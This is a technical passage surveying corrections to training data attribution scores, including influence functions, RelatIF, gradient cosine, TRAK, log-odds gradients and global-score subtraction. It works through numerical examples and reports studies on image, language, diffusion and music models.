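TrackStar(i, test) = (G_test · G_i) / (||G_test|| × ||G_i||)

Step 2 reduces the effect of outlier parameters, which have large gradients on most documents, and step 5 reduces the effect of outlier documents, which have large gradients.

Step 2 alone would not stop an outlier example from getting a high score. If V is 4 for the first parameter of the small model and 1 for the second, the outlier's gradient becomes (3, 8), while a and q1 both become (0.5, 0). The outlier then scores 1.5 for q1, and a scores 0.25. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) treats raw gradients, unit-length gradients and gradients adjusted for the optimizer Adam as three separate options. The Adam adjustment is close to step 2, so it would not correct for outlier examples either.

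Chang and colleagues describe step 5 as equivalent to ℓ-relative influence. The formulas agree because ||G_i|| equals √(u_i · R⁻¹ u_i), where u_i is the gradient after step 3. This is the square root of self-influence with R as the curvature matrix. The interpretation differs slightly because R is a weighted average of two matrices, one built from training gradients and the other from query gradients. The query matrix, which has a weight of 0.99 in the search over the full corpus, is meant to suppress directions that all the queries share, such as those due to a common question template. The denominator therefore doesn't measure only how much a document changes the model's predictions on its training data.

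### The outlier under each score

In the small model, the outlier has gradient (6, 8), a and q1 have gradient (1, 0), and b and q2 have gradient (0, 1). Suppose the curvature is 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, and H and F are the same matrix. Then H⁻¹ g is (1.5, 8) for the outlier, (0.25, 0) for a and (0, 1) for b. The outlier's denominator is √(1.5² + 8²) = 8.14 for θ-relative influence and √(6 × 1.5 + 8 × 8) = 8.54 for ℓ-relative influence.

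| Score | Outlier for q1 | a for q1 | Outlier for q2 | b for q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1.5 | 0.25 | 8 | 1 |
| θ-relative influence | 0.18 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| ℓ-relative influence | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Renormalized influence | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

Every score is zero for b on q1 and for a on q2. The influence function ranks the outlier first for both test inputs, while all four corrections rank a first for q1 and b first for q2. But the outlier is a close second for q2 under both versions of RelatIF, because multiplying by H⁻¹ rotates its gradient towards the flatter second parameter, and dividing by a length doesn't change the direction.

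The corrections agree here because the test gradients lie exactly along the steep and flat directions. With a test gradient of (1, 1), each of the three that use curvature chooses a different winner:

| Training gradient | θ-relative influence | ℓ-relative influence | Renormalized influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 1.41 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| (1, 1) | 1.21 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| (1, 4) | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

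Of the three corrections, only ℓ-relative influence always gives its highest score to a training gradient that points the same way as the test gradient. θ-relative influence is highest when H⁻¹ g_i points along g_test, so it gives higher scores to training gradients tilted towards high-curvature directions. Renormalized influence is highest when g_i points along H⁻¹ g_test, which is tilted towards low-curvature directions.

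Renormalized influence can therefore miss the outliers that H⁻¹ creates. The previous section compared a typical example with gradient (2, 0) and an unusual one with gradient (0, 1), for curvatures of 4 and 0.04 and a test gradient of (2, 0.1). The influence function gave 1 to the typical example and 2.5 to the unusual one. Renormalizing gives 0.5 and 2.5, which widens the unusual example's lead because its gradient is shorter. θ-relative influence gives 2 and 0.1, and ℓ-relative influence gives 1 and 0.5, so both rank the typical example first. Dividing by the gradient norm before multiplying by H⁻¹ corrects for examples that the model predicts badly, but not for examples whose gradients point in a direction few others share.

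These differences disappear with enough damping, which is a constant λ added to every curvature so that H has an inverse. When λ is much larger than the curvatures, H + λI is almost a multiple of the identity matrix, and every score in the table ranks examples as gradient cosine does. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) makes this point about RelatIF. In the example with the test gradient (1, 1), adding λ = 100 makes all three scores rank the training gradient (1, 1) first. RelatIF results are therefore hard to interpret without knowing λ.

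### What each correction costs

To compute influence functions, an implementation calculates H⁻¹ g_test once per test input and takes its dot product with every training gradient. This shortcut does not help with RelatIF's denominators, because each one depends on a different training example.

| Score | Products with the inverse curvature matrix, for n training examples and m test inputs |
|---|---|
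| Gradient cosine, GAS | none |
| Influence function, renormalized influence | m |
| RelatIF, both versions | m + n |

For one test input and 50,000 training images, renormalized influence needs 1 product and RelatIF needs 50,001. RelatIF's 50,000 denominators need computing only once, since they do not depend on the test input. But each product takes a lot of computation, because a network with a million parameters has a curvature matrix with a trillion entries. Barshan and colleagues approximate the matrix by separate blocks, compute all the denominators in advance and then use the usual shortcut for each test input. Hammoudeh and Lowd give RelatIF's heavy computation and its restriction to influence functions as reasons to prefer renormalizing. GAS takes about as much compute as TracIn, which needs a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint, because computing the norms adds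 very little once the gradients exist.

TrackStar compresses gradients first, which makes the curvature step computationally feasible. It computes a vector for each training document once and reuses it for every later query, and its total computation grows linearly with the size of the model and the corpus. However, the vectors for 365 million documents take up 87 terabytes of storage.

### What division throws away

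A score that leaves out the gradient's norm no longer predicts how much a training step on an example would change a prediction. For q1, gradient cosine is 0.6 for the outlier and 1 for example a, although a training step on the outlier would help q1 more than one on example a.

RelatIF does predict a change in loss, but for an unusual intervention. Deleting any example changes its weight by 1/n. If RelatIF limits the movement of the parameters to δ = 0.1, it allows the outlier's weight to change by 0.1/8.14 = 0.012 and the weight of example a to change by 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. If we add an example with gradient (0.001, 0), which the model predicts almost perfectly, its weight may change by 400, although the weights of all training examples sum to 1. The first-order formulas cannot hold for a change that large. The derivation still makes sense in the limit where δ shrinks to zero, but the score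 then does not predict the effect of deleting this example.

Gradient cosine treats the same near-zero gradient as a full-sized vector, so this example ties with a for q1. If a small disturbance changed its gradient to (0.001, 0.001), its cosine with q1 would be 0.71, still higher than the outlier's 0.6.

Rounding alone can produce such disturbances. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999 and two wrong classes 0.00007 and 0.00003. The residual is (−0.0001, 0.00007, 0.00003). If the software stores probabilities as 16-bit numbers, 0.9999 rounds to 1, because the representable numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart. The computed residual is then (0, 0.00007, 0.00003), and its cosine with the true residual is only 0.61. This error is too small to matter in a dot product, but dividing by the length of the residual magnifies it about ten thousand times.

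Excluding examples with tiny gradients would bring back the low-loss penalty, so the score would again miss the groups of similar examples that renormalizing is meant to recover. A support vector machine ignores training examples once it classifies them with a sufficient margin. Their gradients are exactly zero, so they have no direction to recover. Cross-entropy leaves even well-classified examples with a small nonzero gradient, and its size alone isn't enough to tell a useful direction from rounding error.

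A compromise would be to divide by ||g_i|| + c for some small constant c. With c = 0.1, gradients of length 10, 1 and 0.001 would become vectors of length 0.99, 0.91 and 0.01. This limits the outlier's influence and keeps the near-zero gradient small, but a larger c restores more of the penalty on low-loss examples.

Hanawa and colleagues also consider ranking training examples by how close their gradients are to the test gradient, using the score −||g_test − g_i||². This equals 2 g_test · g_i − ||g_test||² − ||g_i||², so it subtracts the squared norm of the training gradient, whereas the cosine divides by the norm. For q1, a scores 0, b scores −2 and the outlier scores −89. The near-zero gradient scores about −1, whatever its direction. A training gradient of (3, 0) would help q1 three times as much as a, but it scores −4 because the distance penalizes a long gradient even if it points in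 exactly the right direction.

Dividing by the norm can penalize a long document for its unrelated passages. Suppose one passage has a gradient that matches the query's exactly and 99 others have unrelated gradients, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another. The dot product of the document's summed gradient with the query's is 1, the same as for the matching passage alone, but the cosine falls from 1 to 1/√100 = 0.1. The document therefore ranks below a short text that contains little besides the matching passage.

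Repetition has the opposite effect. Suppose every token contributes 0.1 in the query's direction and 1 in its own random direction. A single token then has a cosine of about 0.1 with the query. Over a hundred tokens, the shared part adds up to 10, while the random parts partly cancel and add up to about √100 = 10, so the cosine rises to about 0.71. Chang and colleagues suspect that this accumulation explains why TrackStar sometimes returns long or repetitive pages. For a prompt about the language of the word "Présent", one of the top results was a page that repeats a notice about which languages an entry is available in.

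### Learned weights and partial normalization

*Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) normalizes scores instead of gradients. Its method, BIDS, arranges the scores in a matrix with one column for each validation example and standardizes each column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This prevents validation examples with large scores from dominating the selection of training data. Standardizing doesn't change the order of training examples within a column, so an outlier with the highest score in every column still ranks first in each and has the highest average.

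Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, learn how much each part of a network should count. They divide the parameters into groups, such as layers, and compute

score = g_test · W K g_i

where K is the identity matrix for TracIn, or an inverse curvature matrix for methods that use one, and W multiplies each group by a learned weight that cannot be negative. The weights apply only to the test gradient because K g_i is computed once in advance for all training examples. Learning usually takes less than a minute, because there are few weights and the contributions of each group can be computed beforehand.

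The correct attributions are unknown, so Li and colleagues start from the rankings of an existing method. For each query, they treat the k training examples with the highest current scores as correct. They choose the weights that maximize the average of these k scores divided by the norm of the vector of all scores, and they update the top k as the weights change.

Layer-by-layer renormalization rescales each example separately, but these weights are the same for all examples, so an outlier whose gradient is large in every group still has a large gradient after weighting. Dividing by the norm of all scores doesn't help, because that norm is the same for every training example.

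The objective may even favour outliers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most 1/√k, and it reaches this value when k examples have equal scores and all others score zero. A few outliers that dominate every query would bring it close to this maximum, just as a few true matches would. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their weights inherit part of the bias of the method they start from, and they accept this as a trade-off for learning without known answers.

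## Corrections that change the loss or subtract the shared part

Dividing by a norm shortens every long gradient, whatever the cause. Other corrections each target one cause. One changes the loss to remove the factor 1 − p. Others subtract the part of a training example's score that is common to all test inputs, or the part that was already there before training.

### Log-odds gradients

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* computes training gradients from the negative log-odds loss, −log(p_y/(1 − p_y)), instead of cross-entropy. In terms of the logits, this loss is

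−z_y + log Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j)

It differs from cross-entropy only in that the sum leaves out the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the correct logit is −1. For a wrong class i, the derivative is p_i/(1 − p_y), that class's share of the probability held by all the wrong classes. Multiplying these derivatives by 1 − p_y gives p_y − 1 and p_i, which are the entries of the cross-entropy residual. Both losses depend on the parameters only through the logits, so the chain rule extends the result to all parameters:

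gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p_y) × gradient of negative log-odds

Suppose the first of three classes is correct:

| Predicted probabilities | Derivative of cross-entropy | Derivative of negative log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.007, 0.003) | (−0.01, 0.007, 0.003) | (−1, 0.7, 0.3) |
| (0.1, 0.63, 0.27) | (−0.9, 0.63, 0.27) | (−1, 0.7, 0.3) |

The badly predicted example's vector is 90 times as long as the other's under cross-entropy, but the two are identical under log-odds. The log-odds vector always has a length between 1 and √2, so a wrong label can lengthen it by at most about 41%. Software can also compute it directly from the logits, without subtracting a rounded p from 1, which avoids the rounding problem that affects the cosine of tiny gradients.

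Examples with large activations still have long gradients, and influence functions still give unusual inputs an advantage. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* keeps the cross-entropy curvature matrix H in its influence-function methods, because the formula relies on the training objective, cross-entropy, having zero gradient.

For a single label, the new score does not estimate the effect of deleting an example. In logistic regression, the log-odds gradient is plus or minus the input, so the score equals, up to sign and a constant, the target sensitivity that Geertsema and Geertsema separate from the residual. If the model gives an example's label a probability of 0.99, the score overstates the effect of deleting that example a hundredfold, because it leaves out the residual of 0.01. The score may still be better for finding which examples contain the relevant information.

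### TRAK and its factor Q

TRAK, an attribution method that Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, already computes log-odds gradients but then reverses most of their effect. As *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes it, TRAK treats the log-odds f = log(p/(1 − p)) as the model's output and writes cross-entropy as log(1 + exp(−f)). The derivative of this expression with respect to f is −(1 − p). TRAK includes that factor at the end, as a weight Q on each training document d:

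TRAK(d, q) = (1 − p̄_d) × φ_q · (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ φ_d

Here φ is a log-odds gradient compressed by a random matrix, Φ stacks these vectors for all training documents, λ is a damping constant, and p̄_d is the average probability the model gives to the document's tokens.

Q brings back the low-loss penalty for whole documents. In one test, language models had memorized the documents that taught them a set of invented facts. Q was 0.007 to 0.009 for those documents and 0.17 to 0.20 for short, irrelevant texts that the models predicted less well, so the irrelevant texts started with an advantage of about 20 to 30 times. The proposed correction sets Q to 1 for every document.

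### Re-weighting tokens inside a document

For a single label, the two losses give gradients that point in the same direction, so changing the loss leaves gradient cosine as it was. For a document, the direction changes. Write u_t for the log-odds gradient of token t and p_t for the probability that the model gives to that token. The document's summed cross-entropy gradient is

Σ_t (1 − p_t) u_t

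The tokens that the model has learned best have the smallest weights in the sum. Dividing the sum by its norm scales every token's contribution equally, so it cannot restore one that has almost vanished.

Suppose a query has gradient (1, 0). A relevant document has two tokens. One states the fact the query asks about, with u = (1, 0) and p = 0.99. The other is filler, with u = (0, 1) and p = 0.1. An irrelevant document also has two tokens, each with u = (0.1, 0.995) and p = 0.1.

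| Score | Relevant document | Irrelevant document |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, dot product | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Cross-entropy, cosine | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Log-odds, dot product | 1 | 0.2 |
| Log-odds, cosine | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Cosine similarity doesn't help the relevant document, because the filler token supplies nearly all of that document's cross-entropy gradient. Changing the loss puts the relevant document first under both scores. TRAK's Q can't replace the weights inside the sum, because it is a single number per document and doesn't change the balance between tokens.

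*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* checked which tokens benefit from replacing cross-entropy with log-odds. Using plain dot products, it took the ten highest-scoring positions in each document about invented functions and counted how often they held the function's output, the word that answers the query. The output appeared in those positions 0.2 to 1.3 times as often as its share of the text would predict under cross-entropy, and 5.1 to 11 times as often under log-odds.

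The change also raises the weight of uninformative tokens. A model may predict a token confidently because it has learned a fact, because the answer appears two lines above, or because the grammar allows only one word, and the token gets full weight in all three cases. In a second test, on a dataset of facts from encyclopedia abstracts, every training target contained markers before and after the answer that the model predicted almost perfectly. The experimenters removed these markers from the loss and scored only the answer tokens. Uninformative tokens are harder to list in advance for ordinary web text.

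### Scoring only the top tokens

A document's dot-product or influence score is a sum of token scores. For each token, the calculation replaces the document's gradient with that token's contribution to it:

s_t = g_test · H⁻¹ g_t

Most of a long document has nothing to do with the query, and changing the loss or the norm can't fix this. Top-token aggregation addresses it by averaging only the k largest values of s_t, typically with k = 10.

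Averaging scores over all tokens can favor short documents. For example, a 240-token document in which ten tokens score 1 and the rest score 0 has an average of 0.04. A 12-token distractor in which one token scores 1 and the rest score 0 has an average of 0.08, so it ranks higher. These are roughly the document lengths in the test with invented functions. Averaging only the ten largest scores gives 1 for the document and 0.1 for the distractor. Top-token scoring combined with log-odds raised the share of correct documents recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

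Top-k scoring favours longer documents, because they have more chances to produce a high score by accident. If token scores were random noise with standard deviation 1, the ten largest would average about 1.7 in a document of 100 tokens and about 3.4 in one of 10,000. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* states that top-k scoring does not depend on length as long as k is below the length of the shortest document, but this is true only of the divisor. The documents about invented facts all had roughly 200 to 300 tokens, so the test could not reveal the bias.

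Keeping only the largest scores also discards the negative ones, so a document that contains both helpful and harmful tokens looks purely helpful. A token's score does not measure the effect of deleting that token, because the activations at each position also carry information about the text before it.

The method needs scores that can be split by token. Gradient cosine can't be split directly because its denominator depends on the whole document. TrackStar has token scores, but each still includes the document's overall normalization, which selecting the top tokens doesn't remove. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* suggests that this normalization favours short documents but does not verify this explanation.

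Token scores also take more computation. The top-scoring tokens depend on the query, so storing one vector per document is no longer enough. An engineer has to either store a vector for every token or process the corpus again for new queries. For the methods that compress each layer's gradients, token scores took about 2.5 times as much computation. The engineer also has to choose k, and can tune it only on a test with known answers.

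### Subtracting an example's average score

Log-odds and top-token scoring change how each document's gradient becomes a score, but they don't specifically correct for training examples that score high on every test input because the test inputs have something in common. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure that common part and subtract it. They studied music-generation models and wanted scores that could serve as a basis for paying musicians. If a few recordings rank first for almost every generated piece, payments based on raw scores would keep going to those recordings.

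Let τ_it be the score of training example i for test input t, which here is a generated piece of music. They first standardize the scores of each test input over all training examples:

z_it = (τ_it − μ_t) / σ_t

where μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of that test input's scores. As in BIDS, this step leaves every ranking unchanged. Then they split z_it into three parts. The global part is the example's average over all T test inputs:

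global_i = (1/T) Σ_t z_it

The group part is the average of what remains over the test inputs in the same cluster c:

group_ic = average of (z_it − global_i) over the test inputs t in c

The specific part is the rest:

specific_it = z_it − global_i − group_ic

Suppose a training example has standardized scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1 for four test inputs, where the first two inputs form one cluster and the last two form another. Its global part is 3. Its group parts are 1.5 for the first cluster and −1.5 for the second, and its specific parts are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. For each input, the three parts add up to the original score. The decomposition therefore keeps the shared influence and reports it separately, unlike division by a norm. Han and colleagues compare the global part to a general payment for training on copyrighted works, which would not depend on any one output.

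Subtracting the global part shifts all of an example's scores by the same amount, so the differences between its scores across test inputs stay the same. The amount differs between examples, so the ranking of examples for a given test input can change. The outlier from the two-parameter model shows both effects. We assume that the training set also contains thousands of ordinary examples, so that each test input's scores already have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we leave out the group part.

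| Training example | Scores for q1 and q2 | Global part | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 6 and 8 | 7 | −1 and 1 |
| a | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| b | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 and 0.5 |

For q1, the outlier falls from first place to last of the three, and the correct match, a, comes first. For q2, the outlier still ranks above b. The outlier's scores for the two test inputs differ by 2 before and after subtraction, while those of a and b differ by only 1. A long gradient raises an example's average score and widens the spread of its scores, and subtraction removes only the average.

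The algebra gives the same answer. For dot-product scores, leaving standardization aside, the average over test inputs is ḡ · g_i, where ḡ is the mean of the test gradients. Subtracting it gives

(g_t − ḡ) · g_i

The correction subtracts the mean test gradient from each test gradient and leaves the training gradient's length unchanged. The decomposition needs only a table of scores, so it also works on gradient cosines. The outlier's cosines change from 0.6 and 0.8 to −0.1 and 0.1, so a now ranks first for q1 and b for q2.

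Cosine alone would not have been enough in the music models. Han and colleagues scaled the gradients of 480 generated pieces to length 1 and averaged them. The average had a length of 0.19 to 0.29, depending on the model, whereas 480 unrelated directions would give about 0.05. The average cosine between two pieces was therefore only about 0.03 to 0.08, but every test input partly shares this average direction. A training example whose gradient points that way gets a high cosine with many test inputs.

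The results also challenge the usual explanation that some examples are globally influential because their gradients are large. For dot-product scores, the global part had a rank correlation of only −0.06 to 0.15 with the gradient norm. This correlation could miss an effect, because a large gradient can move an example toward either end of the ranking. But ranking examples by global score gave almost the same order as ranking them by cosine with the shared direction (0.99 to 1.00), so differences in norm hardly affected the order. Part of that agreement follows from how the scores are defined. The training examples were also all ten-second clips, so differences in length could not produce large gradients, and a corpus of web pages might behave differently.

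TrackStar's query matrix serves the same purpose. Subtraction needs no access to gradients, but it needs scores for many test inputs. With a single test input, the average equals the score, so subtraction leaves zero. With ten, even pure-noise scores would have about a tenth of their variance in the global part. The result also depends on which test inputs go into the average. If all the test inputs are jazz pieces, the global part includes what jazz pieces share.

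The group part is even more sensitive to such choices. Han and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the 480 pieces into 12 clusters by their scores, and the clusters hardly matched musical genre. Grouping the pieces by genre instead changed about half of the 50 training clips with the highest specific scores for a piece under dot products, cosine and TracIn, and 20% to 36% of them under the other methods. Payments to musicians based on these scores would therefore depend on how the outputs were grouped.

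### Subtracting the scores of the base model

A training example can also have a large gradient because the model was already bad at it before training began. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) studies fine-tuning, which continues training an existing base model on new data. Fine-tuning a language model rarely reaches the minimum that influence functions assume, and Wu and colleagues call the resulting distortions fitting errors.

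Their method, Debias and Denoise Attribution (DDA), starts from the idea that the effect of re-weighting an example depends on its gradient in the trained model and also on its gradient in the base model. They replace the training gradient with

g_i(trained) − W g_i(base)

where W is a matrix that describes how strongly the starting point matters. They assume this form and do not derive it. Because W is hard to compute, they replace it with a single number β, and they leave out the inverse curvature matrix.

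The second step averages the scores over the epochs, the passes through the data. This is TracIn with equal learning rates, up to a constant. Put together, the score is

average over epochs of score(i, test) − score(i, test) in the base model

The combined formula differs slightly from the earlier derivation. It sets β to 1, and its subtracted term uses the test gradient from the base model instead of the trained model.

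A garbled training text might have a dot-product score of 6 both before and after training. The subtraction reduces it to 0, which removes an outlier that the model never learned. A useful example's score might instead fall from 3 to 0.1 because the model learned it. Comparing only the final model with the base model gives −2.9, which becomes +2.9 for Wu and colleagues because they put a minus sign in front of the dot product. The corrected score thus favours examples whose gradients changed during fine-tuning, including those that the low-loss penalty would hide.

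DDA adds one more subtraction, taken from earlier work on tracing errors in generated text. It computes the score for test inputs that the model summarized correctly and subtracts the score for inputs where its summary contained an error. This cancels whatever the two sets have in common.

Wu and colleagues tested the method by planting errors in a dataset of news summaries. They replaced "England" with "China" in half of the summaries that mentioned England, and did the same with three other pairs of places. They then fine-tuned three language models of about 7 billion parameters and checked whether attribution could find the altered examples. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct example ranks above an incorrect one, so chance is 50%. DDA averaged 89.6% over the twelve combinations of model and error, with a range of 82% to 94%. A normalized version of TracIn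 scored 52% to 61%, and BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 69% to 78%.

They also removed each step in turn, for one model and one of the four errors:

| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full method | 93.5% |
| One checkpoint instead of an average over epochs | 84.8% |
| No subtraction of the base model | 67.9% |

Subtracting the base model's scores accounts for most of the gain, at least in this one case. Without it, the method did worse than keyword search, which scored 78.4% on the same error. But the planted examples are mislabelled, so a score that simply favoured mislabelled examples could also do well on this test.

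Subtracting the base model's scores works here because that model could already write summaries, so the difference isolates what fine-tuning added. A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters. Gradients at that point are a poor guide to which texts will stay hard to predict, so subtracting the scores computed from them would not cancel the outliers.

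## Counts of how often the same examples come back

Many of these corrections began when researchers looked up the top-ranked training examples for several unrelated test inputs and kept finding the same ones. Researchers can measure this repetition by scoring many test inputs, listing the top examples for each, and counting how many different examples the lists contain.

### Repeated images under influence functions

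In 2020, Barshan and colleagues took the training examples with the highest positive scores for each of 10,000 test images and counted how many different examples there were. They did this for a logistic regression on MNIST with 92% test accuracy and a small convolutional network on CIFAR10 with 73% accuracy. CIFAR10 is a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They also averaged the probability that each model gave to the labels of these examples, counting each example once. The table gives the number of different examples, with the mean probability in brackets.

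| Score | MNIST, top 1 | MNIST, top 5 | CIFAR10, top 1 | CIFAR10, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 2,704 (0.17) | 4,984 (0.27) | 2,279 (0.43) | 4,869 (0.51) |
| θ-relative influence | 8,582 (0.93) | 29,317 (0.92) | 8,264 (0.92) | 26,381 (0.91) |
| ℓ-relative influence | 8,776 (0.94) | 30,431 (0.93) | 8,336 (0.93) | 26,550 (0.92) |
| Random choice (calculated) | about 9,200 | about 33,900 | about 9,100 | about 31,600 |

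The last row shows the expected result of picking training examples at random. Picking one of n training images at random for each of m test images gives n × (1 − (1 − 1/n)^m) different images on average. The standard training sets have 60,000 images for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR10.

When influence functions rank the MNIST training images for each of 10,000 test images, only 2,704 different training images ever rank first, about 3.7 times each on average. The average doesn't show how evenly the first places are spread. The count and the average would be the same whether one image ranked first 7,297 times and the other 2,703 once each, or every one of them ranked first three or four times.

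The probabilities confirm that most of the repeats are badly predicted examples. On MNIST, the model gave the labels of the top-ranked examples an average probability of only 0.17, so it must have misclassified most of them. This average may understate the problem because Barshan and colleagues removed duplicates, so an image that came first a thousand times counts as much as one that came first once.

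RelatIF may overcorrect, favoring well-predicted examples over badly predicted ones. The CIFAR10 network has about 24,000 parameters and misclassifies more than a quarter of test images, so it probably gives a typical training image a probability well below 0.92.

RelatIF's counts are also close to those of random choice, so a high count does not prove relevance. Barshan and colleagues have separate evidence that RelatIF's choices are not random. They compared the top examples with the training images nearest to the test image by Euclidean distance. On MNIST, 26% to 35% of RelatIF's top examples were also among the nearest neighbours, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% for influence functions. On CIFAR10, the overlap was 2.6% to 5.6% for RelatIF and about 1% for influence functions. Random choice would give well under 0.1%. However, a training image can resemble the test image and still have had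 little effect on the prediction.

The same contrast appears in text. Barshan and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict which of 18 languages a surname comes from. For the Russian surname "Vasyukov", influence functions returned six Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai". RelatIF returned six Russian names ending in "kov". This is a single illustration, and the scores used only the network's last layer.

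### Large language models

The early evidence for large language models is thinner. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) introduced LoGra, which compresses gradients so that influence functions can run on models with billions of parameters. They applied it to three models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters and searched a billion tokens of web text for the passages that influenced each model's outputs. They write that plain influence functions frequently returned outliers with large gradient norms as the most valuable data. They give no count, so "frequently" could mean one query in five or nearly all of them.

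Choe and colleagues therefore switched to ℓ-relative influence. The top passage for a Llama 3 answer about a device for manipulating dreams then came from a scientific article on inducing lucid dreams. Other top passages still had no visible connection to the query, especially for Pythia-1.4B, a smaller model whose outputs were often incoherent. Choe and colleagues suggest that the gradient of an incoherent output contains little meaningful information. They also point out that their billion tokens may contain nothing similar to some queries.

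Counting repeated examples in a small sample of the training data may overstate how often outliers would rank first in the full corpus. Llama 3's pretraining data came to about 15 trillion tokens, so a billion-token sample covers less than 0.01% of it. If the sample contains nothing relevant to a query, a document with a large gradient norm can rank first because its gradient happens to align slightly with the query's.

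### Diffusion models

In the image classifiers above, the same examples kept coming back because the model predicted them badly. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) found another cause in diffusion models, the timestep, which has little to do with the example. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. During training, noise is added to each image at a randomly drawn level, the timestep, and the network learns to predict that noise. The size of the loss gradient depends heavily on the timestep.

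In a diffusion model trained on ArtBench-2, a dataset of 10,000 paintings from two art movements, gradient norms tended to rise towards the later timesteps, where the image is mostly noise. For 50 random training images at one checkpoint, there was a correlation of 0.7 between how near an image's timestep was to the one that gives it the longest gradient and how its gradient norm ranked among all the training images. The images with the longest and shortest gradients looked unremarkable.

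They adapted TracIn to diffusion models by averaging the test image's gradient over timesteps and computing each training image's gradient at the timestep that it had drawn. Then they scored 16 test images on each of four datasets and calculated what share of the top-ranked training images were distinct. They repeated this with unit-length gradients:

| Dataset | Training images | Top 10, TracIn | Top 10, unit gradients | Top 100, TracIn | Top 100, unit gradients |
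|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 59% | 90% | 44% | 82% |
| CelebA (faces) | 100,000 | 31% | 96% | 27% | 88% |
| ArtBench-2 | 10,000 | 29% | 81% | 25% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 73% | 86% | 64% | 77% |

On CelebA, the top-ten lists for sixteen test images contained about 50 different photographs under TracIn and about 153 with unit gradients, out of a possible 160. On Tiny ImageNet, a photograph of a nail on a white background ranked near the top for both a red building and a bottle. Sixteen test images is a small sample, but unit gradients increased the number of different examples on all four datasets.

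When an image draws a timestep with a large gradient, the training step on it really is larger, so TracIn's score is correct for that step. But the image draws a new timestep each time the model trains on it, so the large and small gradients should roughly even out over a long run. TracIn uses only the draws at a few saved checkpoints, so a single draw with a large gradient can make it overstate the image's influence over the whole run. Xie and colleagues traced one painting's general influence to checkpoint 80, where its timestep happened to fall near the one with the largest gradient.

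In another experiment, they took 500 training images with scores near zero for one test image and recomputed the scores at the timestep that gives each image its longest gradient. When ranked by the size of their scores, these images rose an average of 4,287 places out of 10,000. This shows that the timestep strongly affects the ranking, but not that the gradient norm is the reason. If the 500 images started at the bottom, a random reshuffle would have lifted them by about 4,750 places. Changing the timestep also changes the direction of the gradient. Recomputing the scores at random timesteps would have provided a fair comparison.

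Scaling gradients to unit length did not remove all the repetition. On ArtBench-2, about 39% of the places in the top-100 lists went to paintings that were already on another list, compared with about 7% expected from random choice. Some of this overlap may be legitimate because the dataset has only two styles, but something other than gradient length must also cause the repetition.

### A shared direction in music models

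Han and colleagues offer a candidate for what unit gradients leave behind. They fine-tuned four models on 30,000 ten-second clips and split each clip's standardized scores into the global, group and specific parts described in the previous section. The global share is the fraction of the variance in all the scores that belongs to the global part, a clip's average over all 480 generated pieces:

| Score | MusicGen, small | MusicGen, large | InspireMusic, Base | InspireMusic, 1.5B |
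|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 10.6% | 13.1% | 36.0% | 40.3% |
| Gradient cosine | 10.6% | 12.8% | 35.9% | 40.1% |
| TracIn | 13.5% | 13.9% | 45.4% | 65.1% |
| LoGra | 5.9% | 7.0% | 13.2% | 13.4% |
| TRAK (λ = 1) | 3.2% | 2.3% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Random scores | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Each piece's scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the global share equals the average correlation between the score lists of two pieces, counting each list's correlation of 1 with itself. A share of 40% means that the scores for two different pieces have an average correlation of about 0.4. If scores followed a bell curve, a clip in the top 1% for one piece would then have about a 9% chance of being in the top 1% for another. That is nine times the chance level, but much too low for the same few clips to top every list.

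For dot products, clusters of pieces accounted for a further 11% to 21% of the variance, and individual pieces for the remaining 48% to 72%.

Dividing by the gradient norm changed the global share by at most 0.3 percentage points. Some algebra shows why it cannot do more about a direction that all the test gradients share. Let u_i and u_t be the gradients of training clip i and piece t, each scaled to length 1, and let d be the average of u_t over all pieces. Write u_t = d + r_t, where r_t is what distinguishes piece t from the average. Then

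cos(g_t, g_i) = u_i · d + u_i · r_t

The first term is the same for every piece. The gradients in this formula already have length 1, so normalizing them again changes nothing, and a clip whose gradient points along d keeps its advantage for all 480 pieces.

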